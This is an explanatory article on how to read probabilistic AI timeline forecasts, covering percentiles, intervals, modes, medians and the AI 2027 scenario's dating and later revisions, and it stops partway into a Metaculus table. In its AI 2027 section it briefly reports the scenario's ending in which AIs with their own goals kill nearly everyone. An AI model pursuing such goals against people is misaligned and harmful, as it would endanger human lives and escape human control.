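# How to read probabilistic AI timeline forecasts: percentiles, intervals and the errors of estimating them in the head

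## What percentiles and intervals say about a future date

A timeline forecast estimates when an event will happen. Project managers forecast when a building will open, and epidemiologists forecast when an outbreak will peak. A growing number of researchers, companies and forecasting websites forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ, so a forecast of its arrival makes sense only alongside its author's definition.

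A full probabilistic forecast of when an event will happen divides 100% of the probability among all the dates on which it could happen and the possibility that it never does. This is called a forecast distribution. A whole distribution is hard to print or say aloud, so the public usually sees only a few figures taken from it, such as a middle date, perhaps with an early and a late one, or a range. Each of these has an exact meaning, which is often different from what a newspaper reader would assume.

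### Percentiles

A graph of a forecast distribution can show the probability that falls on each year, or it can be cumulative and show the chance that the event has happened by each date. The cumulative graph never falls, since an event that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2036. Percentiles can be read directly from the cumulative graph. The 25th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 25% chance of having happened, and the 90th percentile is the date by which that chance reaches 90%. The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which the event is as likely to have happened as not.

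Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a lognormal waiting time with a median of 6 years and a log-spread of 1. Lognormal means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The log-spread is the standard deviation of that bell curve, and a value of 1 means roughly a two-in-three chance that the wait is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then Φ(ln(*t*/6)), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This gives 4% within one year, 24% within three, 50% within six, 70% within ten and 95% within thirty.

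Running the formula backwards gives each percentile as 6 × e^z, where z is the same percentile of the standard bell curve: −1.28 for the 10th, −0.67 for the 25th, 0.67 for the 75th and 1.28 for the 90th. The percentiles are therefore 1.7, 3.1, 11.8 and 21.6 years.

Few people who quote a timeline have done this arithmetic. Many estimate the percentiles in their heads, from a distribution they never wrote down or checked. Others answer a questionnaire or an interviewer, so their numbers depend partly on the elicitation, the procedure used to draw out and record their probabilities.

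### What an interval leaves outside

The 50% interval runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, which in the example is 3.1 to 11.8 years. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives inside it, a 25% chance that it arrives before year 3.1, and a 25% chance that it arrives after year 11.8. A good forecaster's 50% intervals should miss half the time. If the milestone arrives in year 14, that does not mean the forecast was wrong, because the forecaster gave one chance in five to a wait at least that long. Someone who reads "3 to 12 years" as the earliest and latest possible dates ignores the 50% chance that the milestone arrives outside the interval.

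An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so under the forecast there is a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside it. Here the interval is 1.7 to 21.6 years, and its ends are not limits, since about 4% of the probability lies in the first year and about 5% beyond year 30. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for what he calls transformative AI, loosely AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he kept the median and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. This is consistent with his interval, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival in less than 3 years.

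The median does not sit in the middle of the interval. Halfway between 3.1 and 11.8 is 7.4, and by year 7.4 the example forecast already gives a 58% chance of arrival. The cause is right skew, a shape with an early peak and a long tail of late dates. A quarter of the probability lies between the 25th percentile and the median, and it fits into 2.9 years. The quarter between the median and the 75th percentile needs 5.8 years. With wider intervals the discrepancy grows: the midpoint of the 80% interval is 11.6 years, which is close to the 75th percentile. (For a lognormal forecast the right shortcut is to multiply the two ends and take the square root, and that does return 6.)

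Forecasters also make this mistake in the other direction, when they build an interval around a median in their heads. They might give "six years, give or take three" as a 50% interval. On the example distribution, the range from 3 to 9 years holds only 41% of the probability, because year 9 is the 66th percentile, not the 75th.

### The most likely year, and the average

In a right-skewed forecast the mode, or most likely arrival time, comes well before the median. In the example, the mode is 2.2 years. The chance of arrival is 4% in the first year, 10% in the second and 11% in the third, then falls to 7% in the sixth and under 4% in the tenth. The third year is therefore the best single guess, but it has about an 89% chance of being wrong. The chance that the milestone has arrived by the mode is only 16%, so a forecaster can sincerely call 2.2 years "most likely" while thinking arrival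 by then is improbable.

The mean, or expected value, is skewed toward late dates. It is the average wait over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In the example it is 9.9 years, although the forecaster gives a 69% chance that the event comes sooner. Very long waits raise the average. The 5% of outcomes with a wait above 30 years account for 2.7 of the 9.9 years.

Published AI forecasts have this shape. Ord discusses one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario whose title year many readers took as a prediction. Kokotajlo estimates when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reports it, the mode is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. "2028", "2030" and "some time in the next quarter of a century" are all fair extracts from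 the same forecast, but Ord thinks that none of them does well alone. He writes that academics may hope the public will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they may start to complain that nothing has happened.

Another weakness of the mode is that it depends on how the calendar is divided. In the same forecast, Ord gives a 28% probability to the present US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later. The most likely year, 2028, is in the present term, but the next term is more likely overall because its four fairly likely years together have more probability than the rest of the present term. Percentiles stay the same whether the forecast is divided into months, years or terms.

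### When "never" has a share

The example so far assumes that the milestone eventually arrives. Suppose the forecaster instead gives a 20% chance that it never does, perhaps because of a permanent ban or an earlier catastrophe, and keeps the lognormal wait for the remaining 80%. Every value on the cumulative graph is then multiplied by 0.8, so the curve levels off at 80% instead of 100%.

The new median is the date by which the old curve reaches 62.5%, because four fifths of 62.5 is 50. That takes 8.3 years. The new 75th percentile is the date by which the old curve reaches 93.75%, which takes 27.8 years. There is no 90th percentile, because the forecaster does not give a 90% chance to arrival by any date.

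| | Arrival certain in the end | 20% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 25th percentile | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Median | 6.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 75th percentile | 11.8 years | 27.8 years |
| 90th percentile | 21.6 years | no date |
| Mode | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Mean | 9.9 years | undefined |

The early percentiles hardly notice the change and the late ones run away. The 50% interval now stretches from 3.7 to 27.8 years, and its midpoint, 15.8, is almost twice the median. Raise the share of "never" to 40% and the median itself goes to 15.8 years; at 50% or more there is no median date either. The mean fails at the first trace of "never", since nobody can average a set of waiting times that includes one without end. (Some would call it infinite, which is no more useful.)

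Forecasters often deal with this by reporting the date *conditional* on the event happening. In the example the conditional median is still 6 years, whatever the chance of "never", so a reader who sees "median 6 years" and misses the condition will think the forecast is earlier than it is. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a conditional forecast of this kind. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability of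 such agreement. Conditional on that agreement, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Without the condition, those percentages fall by a fifth, to 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability therefore reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline date of 2050. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians of many people's separate answers as one person's answers, but removing the condition certainly lowers the probabilities.

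### "A two-year timeline"

In casual talk, people mostly don't specify which of these numbers they mean. In the short note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (April 2026), Koby Lewis writes that he first took the two years in "I have a two-year AGI timeline" to be a mean, then realized that the mean is undefined if there is any probability that AGI never arrives. The remaining options were a conditional mean, which averages only over the cases where AGI does arrive, and the median or some other percentile. He guesses that most people intend the median, because sources that state their measure, such as the forecasting site Metaculus, commonly use it. He also allows that some speakers have no particular measure in mind. One reader replied that he usually thinks in terms of the mode, and remarked that this makes timelines sound shorter.

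How much the answer matters depends on the shape of the forecast. With the lognormal shape used above, a log-spread of 1 and no probability assigned to "never", the same two words can mean any of the following.

| What "two years" refers to | Chance of arrival within two years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 16% | 5.4 years |
| Median | 50% | 2 years |
| Mean | 69% | 1.2 years |
| 90th percentile | 90% | 0.6 years |

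Two people who both report a two-year timeline may have medians that differ by more than a factor of four. Someone who says "two years" may also hold the same view as someone who says "five and a half". Lewis suggests that speakers occasionally say which measure they are using, and that they mention the chance of "never" when it is not negligible. This would resolve most of the ambiguity in the table.

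Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends giving two points of the distribution instead of the median year. His preferred short summary of a large survey of AI researchers is that full automation of human work has a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Two points show how wide the distribution is, which a median cannot. He also offers a shorter version, that automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, but this leaves out the probabilities. The interval between the 20% and 80% points holds 60% of the probability, and few readers will guess from "most likely" that the other 40% lies outside it.

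Adamczewski also distinguishes uncertainty about the date within a forecast from disagreement among forecasters. The two are easy to confuse in any forecast by a group. In his analysis, the middle half of the experts gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. That is a range of opinions, with a quarter of the experts on each side of it, and not a 50% interval for the date, although a chart could shade both the same way.

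### Probability intervals and confidence intervals

Each interval so far is a range that the forecaster, given their information and judgement, believes has a stated chance of containing the date. Statisticians' confidence intervals look similar but serve a different purpose, and people often use the term for both.

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. That share is not the probability that the true value lies in the particular range computed from one sample. Jerzy Neyman, who devised the theory in the 1930s, considered whether the percentage could be read that way for a sample already in hand and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative".

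*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows why the distinction matters with an example from the older literature. A 10-metre submarine lies lost on the seabed, with a rescue hatch exactly halfway along. Two bubbles rise straight to the surface from random points along the hull, and rescuers must use them to locate the hatch. One simple method is to take the stretch between the two bubbles as the interval. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the two come from opposite sides half the time. The interval therefore contains the hatch in 50% of repeated samples, which makes it a valid 50% confidence interval.

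Suppose the bubbles surface at 1 metre and 1.5 metres. The hatch is within 5 metres of each bubble, so it lies between −3.5 and 6, and the data support every position in that 9.5-metre range equally. The confidence interval between the bubbles covers half a metre of the range, so it has about a 5% chance of containing the hatch. If the bubbles surface at 0.5 and 9.5 instead, the hatch must lie between 4.5 and 5.5, and the interval is certain to contain it. Both are correct 50% confidence intervals, but it would be badly wrong to give either one even odds of containing the hatch.

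The width of a confidence interval doesn't reliably show how much one knows. In the submarine problem, the interval is narrow when the information is poor and wide when it is good. Morey and colleagues also give a more everyday example. A professor and a student randomly split fifty participants into equal halves, and each computes a 95% confidence interval from one half. The professor gets 53 ± 4 and the student gets 52 ± 2. The student wants to give her average more weight because her interval is narrower. But the average over all fifty participants is 52.5, midway between the two, so giving hers more weight would move the estimate away from the full-sample average.

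A probability interval for the hatch also requires a view of where the hatch might be before any bubble appears. If every spot is equally likely beforehand, the 50% interval is the central half of the spots that the bubbles don't rule out. Statisticians call this a credible interval, and here it has a 50% chance of containing the hatch for any pair of bubbles. A forecaster's 50% interval for the arrival of AGI is also a credible interval. It can't be computed without a prior view, because no one can draw repeated samples of AGI's arrival.

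Credible intervals have a natural reading, but *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) warns that they do not in general share the guaranteed coverage of confidence intervals. Over many data sets, a 68% credible interval need not contain the true value 68% of the time. If the prior view is poor, the interval will be poor too.

Writers don't consistently distinguish the two kinds of interval. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, noted that some textbooks call the range around a forecast a confidence interval. He preferred "prediction interval", since a confidence interval normally concerns a quantity that is fixed but unknown, while a future value is still undetermined when the forecaster writes. A systematic review of empirical studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that misreading confidence intervals was common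 in every population researchers had examined, including people with long experience. AI forecasting uses both kinds of interval. A score measured on a sample of tasks comes with a confidence interval, an expected date comes with a probability interval, and a projection may take the first as an input and report the second.

### What gives one person's 50% a meaning

The method used to compute a confidence interval justifies its percentage. It is less clear what justifies a 50% based on one person's judgement about an event that will happen at most once. If AGI arrives, the date will fall inside or outside a given 50% interval, and neither outcome can show that 50% was the right number.

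A forecaster who gives a 50% interval for a date should be equally willing to bet, at even odds, that the date will fall inside it or outside it. The forecaster can check the interval by asking which bet looks better. If one looks much better, the interval is wrong.

How much a forecaster's interval tells you also depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Calibration can be judged only over many intervals, using the forecaster's hit rate, which is the share of intervals that contained the true value. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), 50% intervals should contain around half of the observed values and 90% intervals around nine tenths. If a forecaster's past 50% intervals contained about half of the outcomes, their stated 50% is usable as a probability. If the intervals contained only a fifth, it is not,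 and laboratory subjects' intervals also tend to contain the true value too rarely.

A good hit rate is not enough, though. A forecaster could reach about 50% with useless intervals by flipping a coin for each question and giving either an interval wide enough to include every possible date or one too narrow to have much chance of being right. The usual remedy, which *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) follows, is to ask for the narrowest distributions that are still calibrated and to grade both qualities with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

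The standard score for a 50% interval is its width plus four times the distance by which the outcome missed it, and lower scores are better. In the running example, the interval from 3.1 to 11.8 years scores 8.7 if the milestone arrives in year 8 and 17.5 if it arrives in year 14. A narrower interval from 5 to 8 years would score 3 and 27. The factor of four encourages forecasters to report the 25th and 75th percentiles they actually believe. Moving the upper end one year later always adds one point for width, but it removes four points if the event comes later still. The move therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a later arrival falls to one in four, which happens at the 75th percentile.

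Checking a forecaster's calibration takes a long record of resolved forecasts, which is slow to build. On twenty unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals will contain between 6 and 14 of the outcomes about 96% of the time. A forecaster whose 50% intervals really contain only 35% of outcomes will score in the same range about three times out of four, so twenty questions are barely enough to distinguish the two. Questions about AI are also related to one another. One surprise in the pace of progress can push a dozen forecasts off in the same direction, and those dozen misses are little more evidence of poor calibration than a single miss.

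## AI 2027: a most likely year read as a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superhuman AI as a story, so it has to give each event one date. AI systems automate programming at a leading American company early in 2027, and then AI research as a whole. Within about a year they have improved themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. When the scenario was published, 2027 was at or near the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, and the lead author's median was already 2028. Many readers nevertheless took the year in the title as the date by which the authors expected all this.

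### How the story got its year

Eli Lifland drafted the first version of AI 2027 early in 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027, and the draft used that year. In February 2025, when the draft was close to final, he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. When the scenario came out in April, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

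The AI 2027 team kept the year anyway. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander gave two reasons: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and it "would be annoying to change". In August 2026, on the AI safety podcast AXRP's episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

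2027 was first one man's median and later roughly the group's mode, but the title stayed the same. Alexander told his readers to think of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". In terms of dates, that is the 20th percentile, meaning there is about a one in five chance that events go at least that fast.

The scenario's own page was less clear. At the start, the authors say they wrote down their "best guess", and a little further on they say their goal is predictive accuracy. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note there that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat longer.

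### Old modes against new medians

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs, finished a new model of AI timelines. Several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. Lifland responded in January 2026 with the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the mistakes into three kinds.

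- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with a new figure of another kind, the model's output when every parameter is at its median. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.
- The same four papers took the date displayed on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when the default settings were Lifland's.

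Lifland conceded that the comparison was "tricky", because the group had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. The group later made Kokotajlo's parameters the website's default.

The medians have the longest record of any series. In this table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

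| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Around New Year 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but measuring from the title year exaggerates the change. If a bare year counts as its midpoint, which is how Lifland plots them, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026. Measuring from the old mode, 2027, to his new median gives three and a half years. Lifland's median moved by three and a half years, but the gap between 2027 and his new median is seven and a half. A reporter who measures from 2027 to Lifland's new median, thinking it is Kokotajlo's, overstates the change in Kokotajlo's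 median threefold.

The model's output with every parameter set to its median need not equal the median of the forecast. Suppose an event needs two stages in sequence, each with the lognormal wait used earlier, which has a median of 6 years and a log-spread of 1. Setting both stages to their medians gives 12 years. If the stages are independent, the median of the total is between 14 and 15 years, because a slow stage can add more time than a fast one can save.

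Even a careful reader could misread the correction. One commented on the AI Futures Project post to ask how a superhuman coder, an AI that only has to excel at programming, could arrive later than AGI. The table gave 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2028 for Lifland for AGI, and 2030 and 2033 for the coder. The group replied that the AGI row held modes, the coder row held medians, and the AGI medians were in another row. Those medians were December 2030 and January 2035, so the coder does come first. The reader answered that the organization was not doing an excellent job of communicating its beliefs, despite being so focused on it.

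The complaint is fair, because Lifland's most likely year for AGI was more than six years before his median, and a table that lists both without emphasizing the difference will mislead most people who glance at it.

### Kokotajlo's distribution as a whole

Toby Ord's figures for Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast are enough to rebuild most of the cumulative graph. The current US presidential term ends in January 2029, so adding up the probabilities for successive terms gives more points on the graph, in addition to the percentiles.

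| By | Chance that TED-AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| Some time in 2027 | 10% |
| End of 2028 (the mode) | 27% |
| Some time in 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| Some time after 2050 | 90% |

The 50% interval, which Ord does not give, therefore runs from about 2028 to about 2036, and the most likely year lies near its early end. At least 10% of the probability comes before the end of 2027, so 2028 has at most 17%, and a prediction of that year alone would probably be wrong. The probability stays high until 2033, at nearly 9 percentage points a year during the next presidential term, and then falls to about one point a year between 2037 and 2050.

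The median alone is no better as a summary. Ord thinks that almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand something like "between 3 and 5 years". Kokotajlo puts only 35% probability on the entire term from 2029 to 2033, so he puts less than that on the narrower range. Ord imagines a policymaker who talks through the distribution with Kokotajlo and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast, but he thinks it is a much better summary than "4 years".

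### Is it misleading to name the mode?

A reader of Ord's essay objected that choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous" when the authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, and argued that they should have set the story in 2029 or 2030. One of the scenario's authors replied that using a mode is fine if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are transparent about it. He added that the story was meant to express Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee.

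Another commenter defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone may expect the work to take six months but write a step-by-step plan that takes four, because he expects delays that he can't name. The six-month figure is better for scheduling, and the four-month plan is easier to follow and criticize. The objector answered that "as expected" then meant the later years, and 2027 was what happens if every improvement arrives without a roadblock. He worried that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will miss the point and say that the forecasters are always wrong. Others thought it more prudent to warn the public early, even about something with less than an even chance of happening so soon.

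The choice of year passes the author's test, because Alexander's one chance in five is above the 15% threshold. The presentation passes only in part. Alexander disclosed the medians at launch, but he did so on his blog, in a post that most of the public never read. Visitors to the scenario itself saw a title and the words "best guess". Ord expects some of the backlash that the objector feared, and he blames it on media outlets that reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction.

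### Why a story of likeliest steps runs early

The step-by-step plan in the analogy can be put in numbers. Suppose a milestone needs two stages, one after the other, and each takes 1, 2 or 3 years with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step gives each stage 1 year, so the story reaches the milestone after 2 years. If the stages are independent, the possible totals have these probabilities:

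| Total | Ways to reach it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1+1 | 16% |
| 3 years | 1+2, 2+1 | 24% |
| 4 years | 1+3, 2+2, 3+1 | 33% |
| 5 years | 2+3, 3+2 | 18% |
| 6 years | 3+3 | 9% |

The most likely total is 4 years, twice what you get by adding the most likely length of each step. The story does follow the most probable single history, one year followed by one year, which has a 16% chance, against 12% for one year followed by three. But three histories last 4 years, and together they are about twice as probable as the only one that lasts 2. The median is also 4 years, and there is an 84% chance that the event comes later than in the story.

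Adding stages makes this worse. With five such stages, the story ends after 5 years, which has a 1% chance, while the average total is 9.5 years.

The effect weakens when the stages tend to be fast or slow together. If they always take equally long, the total is 2 years with a 40% chance and 4 or 6 years with 30% each, so the most likely total is the one in the story, though the median is still 4. This matters for *AI 2027* because Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors expect a short wait for automated coding to go with a short step from there to superintelligence. If little extra computing power turns out to be enough for automated coding, it is probably enough for superintelligence too. But the correlation would have to be strong to change the result in the example, where 4 years remains the most likely total unless the stages move in lockstep in more than about 63% of cases.

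Lifland described a related problem in the same interview. Suppose something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome produces a story with no strange events. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one is 52%. Lifland called such a story "degenerate" and said that he and his coauthors had tried to avoid it, perhaps not hard enough.

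None of this proves that the method led to the 2027 date. AI 2027 was written period by period, then scrapped and written again, a procedure that invites the error. But the year came from Kokotajlo's median, which was an estimate for the whole path, and it fell behind his view because he changed his mind while the draft stayed the same. It is safer to criticize readers who take the sequence itself as evidence for the date, since a sequence can be improbable overall even when each step plausibly follows from the last.

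### What readers make of a range

Forecasters can report an interval instead of a single year, but this relies on readers being able to estimate the probabilities inside it. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested this on 200 psychology students, 194 of whom gave usable answers. Each student read about the annual rainfall in four fictitious towns. For one town, the text gave a 95% chance that a year's rainfall would be within 12 inches of the average. For the other three, it gave a 90%, a 75% and a 60% interval. All four intervals implied nearly the same bell curve. The students then estimated, quickly and without calculating, the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86% for every town.

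Students who saw the 60% or 75% interval gave fairly accurate estimates on average. Those who saw the 90% or 95% interval put too little probability near the middle, and many answered as if every amount of rain inside the range were equally likely. Such a flat distribution was the best fit for 32 of the 194 sets of answers after a 60% interval, and for 94 after a 95% interval. In the latter group, the average estimate for the 6-inch range was 20 percentage points too low.

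Being good with numbers did not prevent this error. After seeing a 95% interval, 52% of the highest scorers on a maths test gave answers that best fitted a flat distribution, compared with 35% of the lowest. Rinne and Mazzocco warn that they fitted each shape to only three answers, so individual classifications are noisy. The students also had only 15 to 20 seconds to answer, and rainfall is easier to reason about than AGI because its distribution is symmetrical.

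Treating every year in an interval as equally likely misleads readers more when the distribution is skewed. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to about 2051, so a reader who does this will put the middle near 2039, nine years later than his median. Readers given only the interval therefore tend to guess too late, whereas those given only the most likely year tend to guess too early.

One commenter on Ord's essay suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which American universities already use to report applicants' test scores. For Kokotajlo in early 2026 these would be about 2028, 2030 and 2036. The rainfall results favour this choice over an 80% or 90% interval because students read only the moderate intervals well, and printing the median stops readers from guessing it. Another commenter doubted that his friends could follow even that. Ord suggested saying instead that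 leading AI forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That describes Kokotajlo's forecast, which gave 76% by January 2037. It is barely true of Ord, whose median is 2038, and false of the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which defines AGI differently. That expert gave only 25% by 2039, even assuming that AGI arrives this century.

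### Broad timelines and the case for planning early

Ord's larger argument is that nearly everyone should hold broad timelines, meaning a distribution that gives real weight to dates from the next few years to many decades away. His first main reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow range would imply that one's peers almost never see things more clearly than oneself. His second is that many of those people have wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave very different medians for when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automated, yet their distributions overlapped a great deal.

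Ord argues that a minister should not choose whichever date in the credible range suits him, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not act as if it won't. Nor should the minister wait for certainty, which will probably come only when transformative AI arrives. Ord also thinks slow projects deserve more credit than they get. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have its effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk.

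A reply to the essay accepted the wide distribution but rejected much of the advice. Its writer gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within 2.5 years and 50% within 5. He mainly argues that effort aimed at early dates can do more good, because such work is more neglected, it is easier to target while less of the world has changed, and the early scenarios are more dangerous. He also expects work done for short timelines to transfer better to long ones than the reverse. One sceptic pointed out that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing ahead, which is a drawback of emphasising short timelines whenever AI research is actually automated.

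The disagreement is partly about dates and partly about leverage, meaning how much good an hour of work does. Ord gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so an hour of work aimed at those worlds must do four times as much good as an hour aimed at later worlds to be equally worthwhile. On his critic's 50%, the two are equally worthwhile when they do the same amount of good. The comparison is a little unfair, because the critic's figure is for fully automated AI research, which would probably come some time before AI that transforms the world. They could still settle the argument without changing their distributions if they agreed on that factor of four. Ord accepts that neglect makes present work on AI safety more valuable, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk that slower projects finish too late.

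Other commenters questioned the milestone. Ord's "transformative AI" covers both AI that could take over the world and AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and the two might arrive years apart. One commenter said that a proper forecast would need a separate distribution for each. Ord agreed that they could arrive at different times, but he saw no sharp, verifiable definition that would work as well as his. He wants to know the date by which work on AI must have had its effect, and a precise question about remote jobs would need a second forecast to connect it to that date.

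### The forecasts up to November 2026

*AI 2027* uses several milestones, and most of the recent changes make sense only if the milestones are kept separate. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI. The AGI medians above are for the TED-AI milestone.

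Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved them earlier again because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

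In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again and clarified what the dates assume. From then on, they would forecast on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The older and newer medians are therefore not strictly comparable, and the newer ones are too early for anyone who expects a serious slowdown.

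The mode can move by a year when the probabilities change only slightly. According to a reader who commented on an AI Futures Project post that summer, Kokotajlo had changed his most likely year for TED-AI from 2027 to 2028, while his probability of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. A headline about the mode would have reported a one-year delay, although that probability had fallen by only two percentage points.

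The change in November was much larger. After an 11-week stay at Anthropic, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

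| Milestone and date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, before the November update | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| TED-AI, January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI, April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The November post's summary gives no new median for TED-AI. The post puts the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%, which is the range of the authors' opinions, not an interval for the date. An author who gives 65% has a median before 2028, and one who gives 35% has a median in 2028 or later.

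The evidence behind the move is hard to check. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and that even among people who fear an AI catastrophe, most still think it likelier in a few years than in a few months. The investor and writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap has been growing. However, he had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, the one company that METR had studied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at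 somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

Kokotajlo's forecasts of April 2025 and November 2026 both single out 2027, but they make different claims about it. In April 2025, 2027 was the mode for a takeoff that he thought would more likely than not come later. In November 2026, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would more likely than not arrive in 2027, and he gave a separate, less certain forecast for AI that outdoes experts at everything. He announced the new forecast by saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", which suggests a return to the old prediction, and the title of the November post is nearly the same.

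## The Metaculus AGI questions: a 50% interval that moves

Kokotajlo and Lifland revise their forecasts every few months, in posts that give their reasons. Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can forecast, combines its users' forecasts continuously and displays the result as a median with a 50% interval. Two of its questions about AGI have run since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets fairly modest tests, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets harder ones. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus displayed these dates:

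| Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
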